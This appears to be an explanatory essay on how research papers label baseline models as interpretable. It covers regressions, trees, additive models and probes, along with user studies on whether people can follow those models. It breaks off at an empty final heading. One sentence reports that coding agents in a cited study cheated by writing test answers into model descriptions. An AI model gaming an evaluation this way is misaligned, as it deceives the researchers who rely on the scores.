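# How research papers choose an interpretable baseline, and what the choice hides

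## What an interpretable baseline is and what it is used for

In machine learning, an interpretable baseline is the simpler model that a research paper presents as understandable and compares with a more complex one. The complex model is usually a deep neural network, and the baseline is usually an older method, such as logistic regression or a decision tree. Researchers test both on the same data. If the network scores higher, readers often take the difference as the accuracy that a bank or a hospital would give up by choosing a model that its staff can understand.

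That reading is valid only if the baseline really is interpretable, and authors can use that label as they like. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that many papers call a model interpretable without defining the word.

### The models, applied to one loan

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan or default. Its records show whether each past borrower repaid, along with a few features, which are the facts that go into the model. The examples below use the debt-to-income ratio, the number of delinquent credit lines (accounts with overdue payments) and the number of recent credit inquiries. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) lists all three among the features that mattered most in its tests. The applicant in the examples has a debt-to-income ratio of 40%, two delinquent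 lines and three recent inquiries. The weights and thresholds are invented.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant. Training means finding the weights that best fit the past borrowers. The sum can come out as any number, which is awkward when the question is yes or no, so logistic regression converts it into a probability. The conversion goes through odds, which UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* defines as the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1. In logistic regression, the weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds:

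log-odds of default = −3 + 0.03 × (debt ratio in %) + 0.6 × (delinquent lines) + 0.2 × (inquiries)

For this applicant the sum is −3 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 0. Log-odds of zero mean even odds, so the predicted chance of default is 50%. With one delinquent line instead of two, the sum falls to −0.6 and the chance to about 35%. Anyone can check this arithmetic with a calculator. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for building its credit models this way.

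A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about a single feature. Does the applicant have more than one delinquent line? If so, is the debt ratio above 35%? Every path ends in a leaf, and the prediction there is the share of past borrowers in that leaf who defaulted. An applicant with two yeses might land in a leaf where 55 out of 100 defaulted. The training algorithm picks the questions and the thresholds. A small tree is short enough to read aloud. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) describes one for household income in four sentences, one per leaf.

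A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. In a random forest, each tree trains on a different random part of the data, and the forest averages their outputs or takes a majority vote. Gradient boosting builds the trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost, which appears in many results tables, is a widely used program for boosting. Each step in an ensemble is still a threshold on one feature, as in a single tree, but there are far more steps. Liu and colleagues count 32,000 rules in a boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep with up to 64 leaves.

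A generalised additive model adds up one curve per feature. The logistic regression above adds the same 0.03 for every extra point of debt ratio, whereas an additive model can learn a curve that stays flat up to 30% and then climbs steeply. The bank can plot the three curves, read the applicant's value off each and add the three numbers. The Alan Turing Institute's *Generalized Additive Models* classes the method as "intrinsically interpretable" for this reason. The basic version cannot express interactions, for example that a high debt ratio is dangerous only for people who already have delinquent lines. Modellers can add terms for combinations of features, but Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that the number of possible terms grows very fast. Going from three features to fifty raises the number of pairs from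 three to 1,225, not counting triples.

A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The units' outputs are called activations. A loan network might turn the applicant's three features into 64 activations, turn those into 64 more, and finish with what amounts to a logistic regression on the last 64. That final step is no harder to compute than the bank's formula above, but its inputs are harder to interpret. Activation 17 might be 2.3 for this applicant, and nobody has given that number a meaning.

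Researchers use two further tools to find such meanings, and both also appear as "interpretable" entries in comparisons. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they take a reading without changing the network. The bank could freeze its loan network, run past borrowers through it, record the 64 activations for each, and fit a logistic regression that predicts a known property from them, such as whether the borrower has a mortgage. If the probe works on borrowers it has not seen, the layer carries information about mortgages that a weighted sum can extract.

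A probe can also predict the same thing as the network. Alain and Bengio trained such probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The probes' error rate was 99% on the raw image and fell at almost every step to 31% at the deepest layer they list. A paper can include a probe that predicts default in this way in its results table, beside the full network, as a simpler alternative.

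The other tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. "Feature" here means a recurring pattern in the activations, no longer a column in the bank's records. The autoencoder is trained to match the original activations while keeping most of the dictionary at or near zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry then stands for one thing a person can name. In *XNNTab*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tried this on small networks for spreadsheet-like data, including one they trained on 1,000 credit records. They found 57 dictionary features for the credit data and used a separate program to describe features by rules with two or three conditions each. On average, 19 features were active in a single credit decision, so a person who wants to follow that decision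 has about 19 rules to read.

### The two jobs of a baseline

An accuracy score means little without a comparison. *Classify*, a textbook chapter on logistic regression (Gerbing, 2026), gives the example of a supplier whose aircraft parts are sound 99.9% of the time. A model that calls every part sound is right 99.9% of the time but misses every part that will fail. Researchers therefore compare a new model first with a null model, which always gives the most common answer, and then with simple trained models. Used this way, the baseline sets the minimum accuracy the new model should beat and shows whether a complex model is accurate enough to justify its complexity.

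A baseline has to be strong to be useful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control and warns that a weak one can make a mediocre method look good. When *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) revisited a study that predicted deaths from Covid-19, a well-built baseline beat both the study's own baseline and its deep learning model.

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, checked for the same problem on a larger scale. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in Nature, Science and Cell-family journals, each of which used a deep learning method, and had the language model Claude Opus 5 write a baseline for every task. Each baseline had half an hour on ordinary processors and no pretrained components. They then measured how much of the deep model's advantage the baseline recovered:

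(baseline score − trivial score) ÷ (deep model score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a null model or a similarly crude rule. The median across tasks was 95.5%, and the typical baseline matched or beat the published deep model on 12 of the 36 tasks. This is strong evidence that many deep models are more complex than their performance justifies, but it is not evidence about understanding. Of the 157 baseline scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. These methods are fine for setting an accuracy floor, where only the score matters.

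The baseline's other use is to show how much accuracy a user would have to give up to understand the model. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) calls this the "price of interpretability" and reports a gap of about six percentage points between a random forest and a decision tree of depth two on a German credit dataset. The two models also met different standards of fairness between groups, so the gap may not come from interpretability alone. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression is still the default in regulated retail lending, and one line of research keeps it as the interpretable baseline while adding a nonlinear correction.

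A baseline can predict very well and still be hard to interpret. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, gave them an A+ as predictors and an F on interpretability, as quoted by Liu and colleagues. A logistic regression on three features may deserve roughly the opposite grades. This becomes a problem when a paper uses one row of a table as both the strong baseline and the interpretable one, but justifies it as only one of them. Boosted trees will satisfy a reviewer who asks for a strong baseline, but they may not satisfy a loan officer who has to explain a refusal.

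### One table and two prices

In this invented example, the bank's researchers test three models on new applicants. Half of these applicants defaulted, so a null model would score 0.50.

| Model (invented results) | Share of applicants classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.78 |
| Boosted trees | 0.84 |
| Deep network | 0.85 |

If the researchers label logistic regression the interpretable baseline, the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model is 0.85 − 0.78 = 0.07, or seven extra mistakes per hundred applicants. If they label the boosted trees interpretable instead, the loss is 0.85 − 0.84 = 0.01, or one extra mistake per hundred. The two figures differ only because of which model is labeled interpretable, since the models and their predictions are the same in both cases.

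The label can still affect which model managers choose. They may well give up on understanding their model if the reported performance loss is 0.07. If the loss is only 0.01, they may choose the model labeled interpretable, even though it consists of several hundred trees that no loan officer can follow.

The same table is much easier to interpret when the baseline is used as an accuracy floor, because the comparison doesn't require judging how readable each model is. By the measure that Ellington and colleagues use, logistic regression recovers 0.28 of the 0.35 gap between the null model and the deep network, or 80%. The boosted trees recover 97%, so they are the better floor, and the deep network improves on them by only 0.01.

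Papers disagree about the middle row. Elhadri and colleagues mark logistic regression and decision trees as interpretable in their results, and random forests and XGBoost as not interpretable. Wang (2025) uses both labels in *AMBIT*, which predicts taxi trips between zones of New York City by starting from a physical formula and correcting it with gradient-boosted trees. Wang calls these "interpretable tree models", but calls the main comparison model, XGBoost predicting the trips directly, "a strong black-box comparator". The formula adds some structure that a person can read, but the trees that correct it are the same kind of model as XGBoost.

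Even among the less disputed candidates, the choice of baseline changes the measured performance gap to black-box models. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) report in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that the average gap is twice as large for a linear model as for an additive one.

A sounder definition of the accuracy lost to interpretability does not depend on which models a paper labels interpretable. The loss is the accuracy of the best available model minus that of the best human-checkable model. A model is human-checkable, roughly, if the people it is for can follow its steps from input to output and find errors in them within a stated time. The invented table may not include the best such model. Suppose the bank's staff could have checked a generalised additive model that would have scored 0.83, but nobody ran one. Then the real loss is 0.02, and the other 0.05 of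 the table's 0.07 gap comes from leaving that model out. Or suppose the logistic regression runs on 300 engineered inputs that no loan officer can make sense of, and the best model they can check scores 0.74. Then the loss is 0.11, which is more than either version of the table shows.

A wrong label can therefore make the measured loss of accuracy too large or too small. This matters for the broader belief in an accuracy–interpretability trade-off, which holds that a model can be made easier to understand only by making it less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that such a trade-off must exist, and asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep model from 2018. The belief also appears outside lending. Seet and colleagues worry that opaque models make it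 hard to tell which values an AI system has learned. They treat tree ensembles as more interpretable than deep networks and base part of an argument about safer AI hardware on that comparison.

Two questions therefore need separate answers: can people check the reasoning of the model labeled interpretable, and if they can't, how much of the supposed trade-off is left?

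## What it takes for a person to check a model's reasoning

When a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, several people may want to check the model's reasoning. A loan officer has perhaps ten minutes to check the result for one applicant, while an auditor has a month to find out whether the model goes wrong for anyone. The same model can be checkable for one of them and not the other, so calling it interpretable leaves unclear who can check it. Better definitions specify who does the checking and what that person must be able to do. In experiments, people manage this less often than the definitions suggest.

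### Three senses of transparency

Lipton separates transparency, meaning a person can understand how a model works, from post-hoc explanation. He splits transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. The bank's logistic regression on three features easily meets this standard. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that people can only disagree about it within a few orders of magnitude, and a billion multiplications is too many for anyone.

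A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, such as "every extra delinquent line adds 0.6 to the log-odds of default". A model can be easy to work through by hand without being decomposable, and vice versa. If a bank replaced the three features in its default model with anonymous scores, a loan officer could still do the sum but could not tell whether a weight of 0.6 was sensible. Lipton notes that decomposability rules out models with heavily engineered or anonymous inputs, however simple their form.

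Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on new data, but they can't prove this for modern deep learning. The guarantee helps an engineer who retrains the model every month. It does little to help the loan officer check the model's reasoning, because a logistic regression on 10,000 inputs has the same guarantee and still has too many inputs for a person to check.

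*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of supposedly interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. It also includes generalised additive models as decomposable, though it acknowledges that they are computationally complex. The benchmark therefore uses "interpretable" both for models that a person could run by hand and for models whose curves a person can only inspect one at a time.

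None of the three senses corresponds to the usual families of models. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large linear model or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a hypothetical network with three inputs, four hidden units and one output has 16 weights. A logistic regression on 300 engineered inputs has 300 weights, so running it by hand takes almost nineteen times as many multiplications. The regression may still be easier to understand, but only if its reader knows what the 300 inputs mean.

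### Model size and path length

Lipton also points out that simulatability could refer to the size of the whole model or to the amount of computation needed for one prediction. In a decision tree, size can grow much faster than computation, because each extra level can double the number of leaves but adds only one question to any path. The table lists both quantities for four models of the kinds already described.

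| Model | Size of the whole model | Steps for one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 3 features | 3 weights | 3 multiplications |
| Full decision tree, 20 questions deep | 1,048,576 leaves | 20 questions |
| 500 boosted trees, 6 questions deep | up to 32,000 leaves | up to 3,000 questions |
| Neural network with two layers of 64 units | 4,352 weights | 4,352 multiplications |

A loan officer with the applicant's file could follow 20 questions in a couple of minutes and confirm that the decision tree leads to a refusal. An auditor who wants to know whether any combination of answers leads to an absurd decision has a million leaves to read. Linear models and ordinary neural networks use every weight for every applicant, so checking even one decision means going through the whole model.

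A short path can also explain little. It shows how this applicant answered 20 questions, but if the applicant asks what would have happened with one fewer delinquent line, the answer may be in a branch the officer has not looked at.

Models built from short rules can also be hard to check, because a person can read any single rule but has to reconstruct the prediction from all the rules that apply. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examined RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS, three methods that combine many small if-then rules, on five datasets. Several rules about the same features may apply to one case and push the prediction in opposite directions, so no single rule gives the model's conclusion about those features. Other rules use one feature at several thresholds, so their effects add up without a clear boundary. Counting the readable rules does not measure how hard it is to reconstruct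 the prediction from them.

### A criterion that covers the parts and their combinations

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) tried to turn these intuitions into a test that a regulator could apply. They complain that inherent explainability, which others call inherent interpretability, is usually judged by "we know it when we see it", a standard nobody can audit.

They first define an explanation relative to its context, as a representation of the model in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. It succeeds if it is accurate, the audience understands the language and it serves the purpose. An explanation of the bank's model may therefore work for a statistician who wants to debug it and fail for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

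Next, they draw the model as a graph, in which each node is an operation and the connections show where numbers flow. Regressions, trees and neural networks all fit this format. The person explaining the model marks off a part of the graph and attaches two things to it: a hypothesis about what the part does, and evidence that the hypothesis is true. One of their examples is a part that computes

f(age) = β₁(age − 50)² + β₀

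The hypothesis is that this part creates a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence comes from calculus. The slope, 2β₁(age − 50), is zero at age 50, and the second derivative, 2β₁, is positive whenever β₁ is, so the curve has a minimum there. A patient can understand the hypothesis without following the proof. When the algebra is too hard, Merry and colleagues accept experiments as evidence, such as removing the part and observing how the predictions change. The standard of proof also depends on context, because the audience has to accept the method of verification.

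An explanation of a model must cover how its parts combine as well as what each part does. Suppose one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. A reader who understands both still doesn't know whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them or does something more complicated. Each combination therefore needs its own hypothesis and evidence. The explanation is complete when it covers every part (structural coverage) and every combination (compositional coverage), and joins them into a single account of how the model gets from its inputs to its output.

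A model is *explainable* if an account of its reasoning exists, and *explained* once somebody has produced and verified that account. Authors who call a baseline interpretable usually rely on the claim that it is explainable, but a reader who wants to check the baseline needs it to have been explained.

The criterion gives the expected result for a regression with five features. Each feature contributes its weight per unit, and most people can understand that the five contributions add up. With 10,000 features, each part is just as easy to explain, but a reader who is told that all 10,000 add up learns only that the model is linear. Merry and colleagues say that the regression could still be explained if its features formed meaningful groups. For example, age, sex and ethnicity could be combined into a demographic risk, which could then be combined with a group of lab results. Automatically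 generated features may not form such groups, in which case nobody can write the explanation.

Dense neural networks fail earlier, when a person tries to identify their parts. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so nothing marks where one meaningful part ends and another begins. Merry and colleagues take a small network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output. It has 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 = 336 connections, so there are 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, subsets of connections that could count as parts. In a sparse network, most of those connections are missing. A unit that feeds only three of the 16 units in the next layer marks off a piece that a person can study and describe. This is why a sparse network could pass where a large regression does not.

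A large number of subsets does not by itself make a model's parts hard to find. A regression with 10,000 features has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets of connections, far more than the small network, yet its parts are trivial to find. The dense network is harder because it has no visible boundaries between parts, though a clever search might find boundaries that the wiring does not show. The criterion also seems lenient toward trees. Merry and colleagues explain how a tree's paths combine by saying that exactly one path matches any input. That is still true of a tree with a million leaves, but it is as unhelpful there as saying "all 10,000 features add up" is for the regression. They do allow that a tree fails the criterion if a person cannot find a hypothesis for some of its paths.

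They offer the criterion only as a sufficient condition. A model that meets it is explainable, but one that has not met it may be explainable in some other way, or may meet it once someone does the work. A paper could therefore use the criterion to defend calling its baseline interpretable, but not to show that the rival neural network cannot be understood.

Merry and colleagues' worked example is PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. The full explanation has 12 hypotheses about single predictors (for instance, each extra year of age raises the risk by roughly 7–8%), four about clinically meaningful groups and one about how everything combines. They drafted it with generative AI and checked it by hand against the original publications. They wrote it for academics who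 already work with predictive models, and did not test whether doctors or patients could use it.

User studies are needed to show whether a person can check a model's reasoning, because the answer depends on what people can do in a given time. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) argues that once people fix their premises about what interpretability requires, they can settle formally, by analysis or measurement, whether a model has it. But the paper requires user studies for any claim that a human can correctly predict a model's behavior on new inputs, and human-checkability is a claim of that kind.

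### When people run the models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested Lipton's idea of simulatability literally. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three units in a hidden layer. The models used two, three or five inputs with names like "a" and "b", so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. They showed the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets with blanks for each multiplication and sum, which required only arithmetic.

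Participants first ran the model on one input and answered yes or no. Then the researchers changed one number slightly and asked what the model would answer now. For this "what if" question, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Guessing would have been right half the time on either question. The results cover the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had really tried.

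| Model | Ran it correctly | Answered "what if" correctly | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The ranking agrees with the common belief that trees and logistic regressions are easier to follow than neural networks. Even so, more than a third of people got the wrong answer from a logistic regression with at most five inputs and a worksheet to guide them. Some of the right answers must also have been lucky guesses. If everyone who failed to work out the answer guessed at random, only about 27% of participants worked through the regression correctly, and about 54% the tree. So although a person with a calculator can in principle check the bank's formula, they may still make a mistake.

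The regression's lead over the network also depends on what people are asked to do. Slack and colleagues found no significant difference between the two when people had to run the model themselves, probably because the worksheets looked so similar. The regression was clearly ahead only when people had to judge the effect of a change. With the network, they were right 54% of the time on that task, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

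To compare different kinds of models, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs on a given input. In one example decision tree, an input that reaches a leaf after five questions takes 17 operations, and one that reaches a leaf after ten takes 32. Participants took longer as the count rose for every kind of model, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose only for decision trees. The other two kinds of model showed no clear trend, perhaps because their counts varied too little or because some participants never understood the task. The researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the neural networks were that large, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the model type.

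The participants were members of the public who were paid $3.50 to do arithmetic on meaningless letters. A trained loan officer working with familiar quantities would probably do better. The models were also far smaller than those in most published comparisons. The researchers had planned to include models with ten inputs but dropped them because people took too long in pilot studies.

### When people can see the model and miss its mistakes

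Running a model correctly is useful for oversight only if it helps people decide when to believe the result. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a linear regression.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and whether participants saw its weights or only a black box. A further group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference in their behavior came from how the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each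 new apartment, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions, and this result held up in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US median. But people who saw all eight weights of the larger model were worse at guessing predictions than people in the other groups, including those who saw no weights.

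Understanding the model better did not lead people to rely on it more. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the small, visible model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box. In the first experiment they reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the difference in confidence was not significant in the second. They would have done better to rely on the model more, since its average error was lower than theirs.

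A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured trust by how far participants changed their minds. Each gave a first estimate u₁, saw the model's prediction m, and gave a final estimate u₂. The weight of advice is

|u₂ − u₁| ÷ |m − u₁|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and revises their estimate to $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large black box.

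The regression added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights, including the one that caused this error, corrected the price less than people who could not see them.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual, and that guessing the model's price first had anchored them on a figure that was too high. In the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the weights did no worse than the rest. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and showed half of them a message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less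 when there was no message, but the difference between them and people shown the black box was no longer significant when there was one.

The harm is real but fairly easy to remove, and it may not extend to experts or other kinds of model, since the experiments used only laypeople and linear regressions. The researchers themselves benefited from seeing the weights. They designed the trick apartments by reading the regression, noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, and working out where that would make the prediction wrong. Seeing a model's weights can therefore help someone looking for its faults, even if it distracts someone trying to price an apartment.

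### Predicting, understanding and catching errors

These results make more sense if checking a model involves three separate abilities. The first is predicting the output, as when the officer can work out that the model will give this applicant a 50% chance of default. The second is understanding why the model gave that result, which means knowing which facts drove it and what would have changed it. The third is noticing when the result, or the rule behind it, is wrong.

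Catching a model's error takes knowledge from outside the model, because a person who runs a faulty model perfectly gets the faulty answer. Merry and colleagues accept this. They require evidence only that a hypothesis is true of the model, so a model can be fully explainable and still wrong about the world. Lipton mentions a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide who needs urgent care would have put them in danger. A doctor who reads "asthma lowers the risk" can object without calculating any predictions, while someone with no medical knowledge could simulate the whole model and not notice the problem.

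People's ability to predict a model's output also doesn't always match their understanding of it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort line charts into two classes. Heatmaps marked the parts of each chart that the AI had supposedly used, and the researchers controlled how accurate the heatmaps were. Participants practiced on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's classifications of 20 more without it.

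The 51 people shown fully accurate heatmaps predicted the AI's decisions correctly 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Some did very well, while others stayed near chance. Twenty-three people predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, but only 12 of them could name the pattern the AI used. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. People who could name the pattern were usually good predictors (12 of 14). Some of the other 11 good predictors may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, so the true gap between predicting and understanding could be smaller.

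The same study suggests that asking people whether they understand a model is an unreliable way to find out if they do. When the heatmaps were only 55% accurate, participants predicted the AI's behavior barely better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% when the heatmaps were perfect. Baer and colleagues studied post-hoc explanations, not models that people could read directly, but there is no obvious reason to think that people judge their own understanding better when they look at a regression.

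Other recent studies have reached different conclusions about whether transparency improves decisions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly bike rentals with help from a generalised additive model, and showed only some of them the model's curves. Among those who had to choose whether to rely on the model, 64% chose it after seeing the curves and 60% without them. Average errors were 109 bikes with the curves and 116 without. Neither difference was significant. Letting people adjust the prediction by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who relied on the model from 51% to 74%.

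The curves may still have been useful. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect that small. People also saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose. Still, the finding fits the apartment experiments: on an everyday task, showing laypeople an interpretable model changes their decisions little.

Better evidence for transparency comes from medicine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people used AI help to mark arousals, or brief disturbances of sleep, in patients' recordings. On a measure that penalizes both missed events and false alarms, transparent help improved their scores by 18% on average over black-box help. The advantage rose to about 30% when they used the AI for quality control, but it was not statistically significant when the researchers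 compared total counts of arousals. Quality control is a search for errors, so transparency may help most when a person's job is to find them.

### Language models as stand-in readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to replace the human reader with a language model. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, wrote 200 such tests. In each one, a language model must answer a question about a trained model using only a text description of it, such as what the trained model will predict for a certain input, which feature matters most, or what input would produce a given output.

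On the tests held back for the final evaluation, ordinary linear regression scored 69% and a small decision tree 66%. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data and the most accurate of the standard models Singh and colleagues tried, scored 17%. People would expect roughly that order. However, the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, scored only 49%. A person can take in one of its curves at a glance, but a language model reads the curve as a long table of numbers, so the language model's difficulty may be a poor guide to a person's. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their scores and human understanding is unclear.

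They also used the scores as a target, and had coding agents invent new models that were both accurate and easy for a language model to read. Some of the agents cheated by writing the answers to the test questions into the description. HingeEBM, one of the successes, predicts nearly as well as TabPFN and scores 71%, but its description shows a simplified straight-line effect for each feature, while a more exact model makes the predictions. Someone who checks the printed equation is therefore checking an approximation. The equation is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to an inherently interpretable model, and readers could not see the difference in a table that reports only the two scores.

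A language model may also get the right answer without using the description. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. They chose the test cases so that the classifier got half of them right, which means a reader who always gave the true answer would match it 50% of the time. Given only the task and the class names, the language models matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they must have repeated at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

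An earlier paper, *ConSim* (2025), had tried to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues tested an explanation designed only to reveal which profession each label stood for, and it outscored every real method. They recommend including such an explanation in future tests, along with more cases where the classifier is wrong, because only those cases separate knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the task.

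Human participants can take the same shortcut, which is why both Slack and Baer used meaningless data. But a language model's success is weaker evidence for another reason. In people, the abilities to predict, explain and diagnose errors tend to go together, though imperfectly. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that AI systems are more likely to have one of these abilities without the others, because separate internal mechanisms may support each one. If so, a language model's ability to simulate a baseline is little evidence that it could find the baseline's faults, and even less that a loan officer could.

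When tested directly on finding a model's faults, language models do well even without seeing inside it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested a language model on 24 clinical models with planted flaws, such as a reversed effect for a known risk factor. The language model could only submit inputs and look at the outputs. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. An ordinary audit script found all 24 flaws, although it relied on a list of established risk factors to catch the reversed effects. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, but the result shows that catching errors does not always require an interpretable model.

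The language model missed only one flaw, a reversed effect in a logistic regression that predicted death, and it missed it in all three attempts. This was the smallest of the reversed effects, and so the hardest to notice from outputs alone. A reversed effect in a logistic regression normally appears as a weight with the wrong sign, so a doctor who knew which sign to expect could spot it by reading the model.

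## How papers decide which model to call interpretable

Researchers rarely test a baseline on people before they call it interpretable. Most rely on the type of model, a citation, their own judgment, or a separate method that explains the model's outputs afterwards. These take less work than such a test and can lead to the right label, but none of them shows whether a person can follow the model.

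### Labels by type and by citation

By convention, researchers call trees and regressions interpretable, but not neural networks. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (Alvero, Dong and colleagues, 2025) follows this convention when it revisits an earlier analysis of college admissions essays and calls its linear model interpretable in passing. The paper is about whether sociologists should adopt the newest text-analysis methods. Most readers will know what "interpretable" means here, but they can't tell from the word how many inputs the model has or whether anyone could make sense of them.

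When a paper cites a source for calling a model interpretable, the source may attach conditions to that claim. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) calls classification trees "among the most interpretable of models" and cites Rudin's paper against black boxes. Rudin recommends simple models, but also writes that interpretability depends on the domain and so can't have an all-purpose definition. For structured data, Rudin suggests keeping models sparse, because people can handle only about seven things at once. A tree with hundreds of leaves fails that condition, but the citation still appears to support calling it interpretable because it is a classification tree.

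### The chart that ranks model types

A chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, makes the convention look like a finding. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), an invitation for research proposals issued that August, asserts an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. It gives deep learning as an example of the most accurate and least explainable methods, and decision trees as an example of the reverse, but offers no measurements for either claim.

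The day after the invitation came out, the program's manager presented the chart to potential applicants. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, places about a dozen types of model on a graph of prediction accuracy against explainability, and marks explainability as "notional", meaning that the positions illustrate an idea and are not measurements. Gunning and Aha also call it a notional graph when they reprint it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (AI Magazine, 2019), and Turek keeps the word in later DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Rudin reproduces the chart to criticize it, objecting that it was not generated from data and that its axes have no units. DARPA and Rudin agree that nobody measured the positions, but they disagree about whether the trade-off shown in the chart is real.

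DARPA used the chart to pitch funding for methods that would be more explainable at the same accuracy. A sketch was enough to convey that goal, but it is much weaker support for calling a particular baseline interpretable. The chart treats decision trees as one type, so it does not distinguish a tree with four leaves from one with a million. Logistic regression, the default in regulated lending, does not appear on it by name.

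DARPA planned to measure explainability. According to its invitation, a government evaluator would test existing machine-learning methods to establish baseline figures. Gunning and Aha write that the effectiveness of explanations has to be judged by how they help users. The chart came before any of those experiments. Others, including Herm and colleagues (2022), have since tested the ranking on users. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) cites their study under the title "Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!"

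### Explanations attached afterwards

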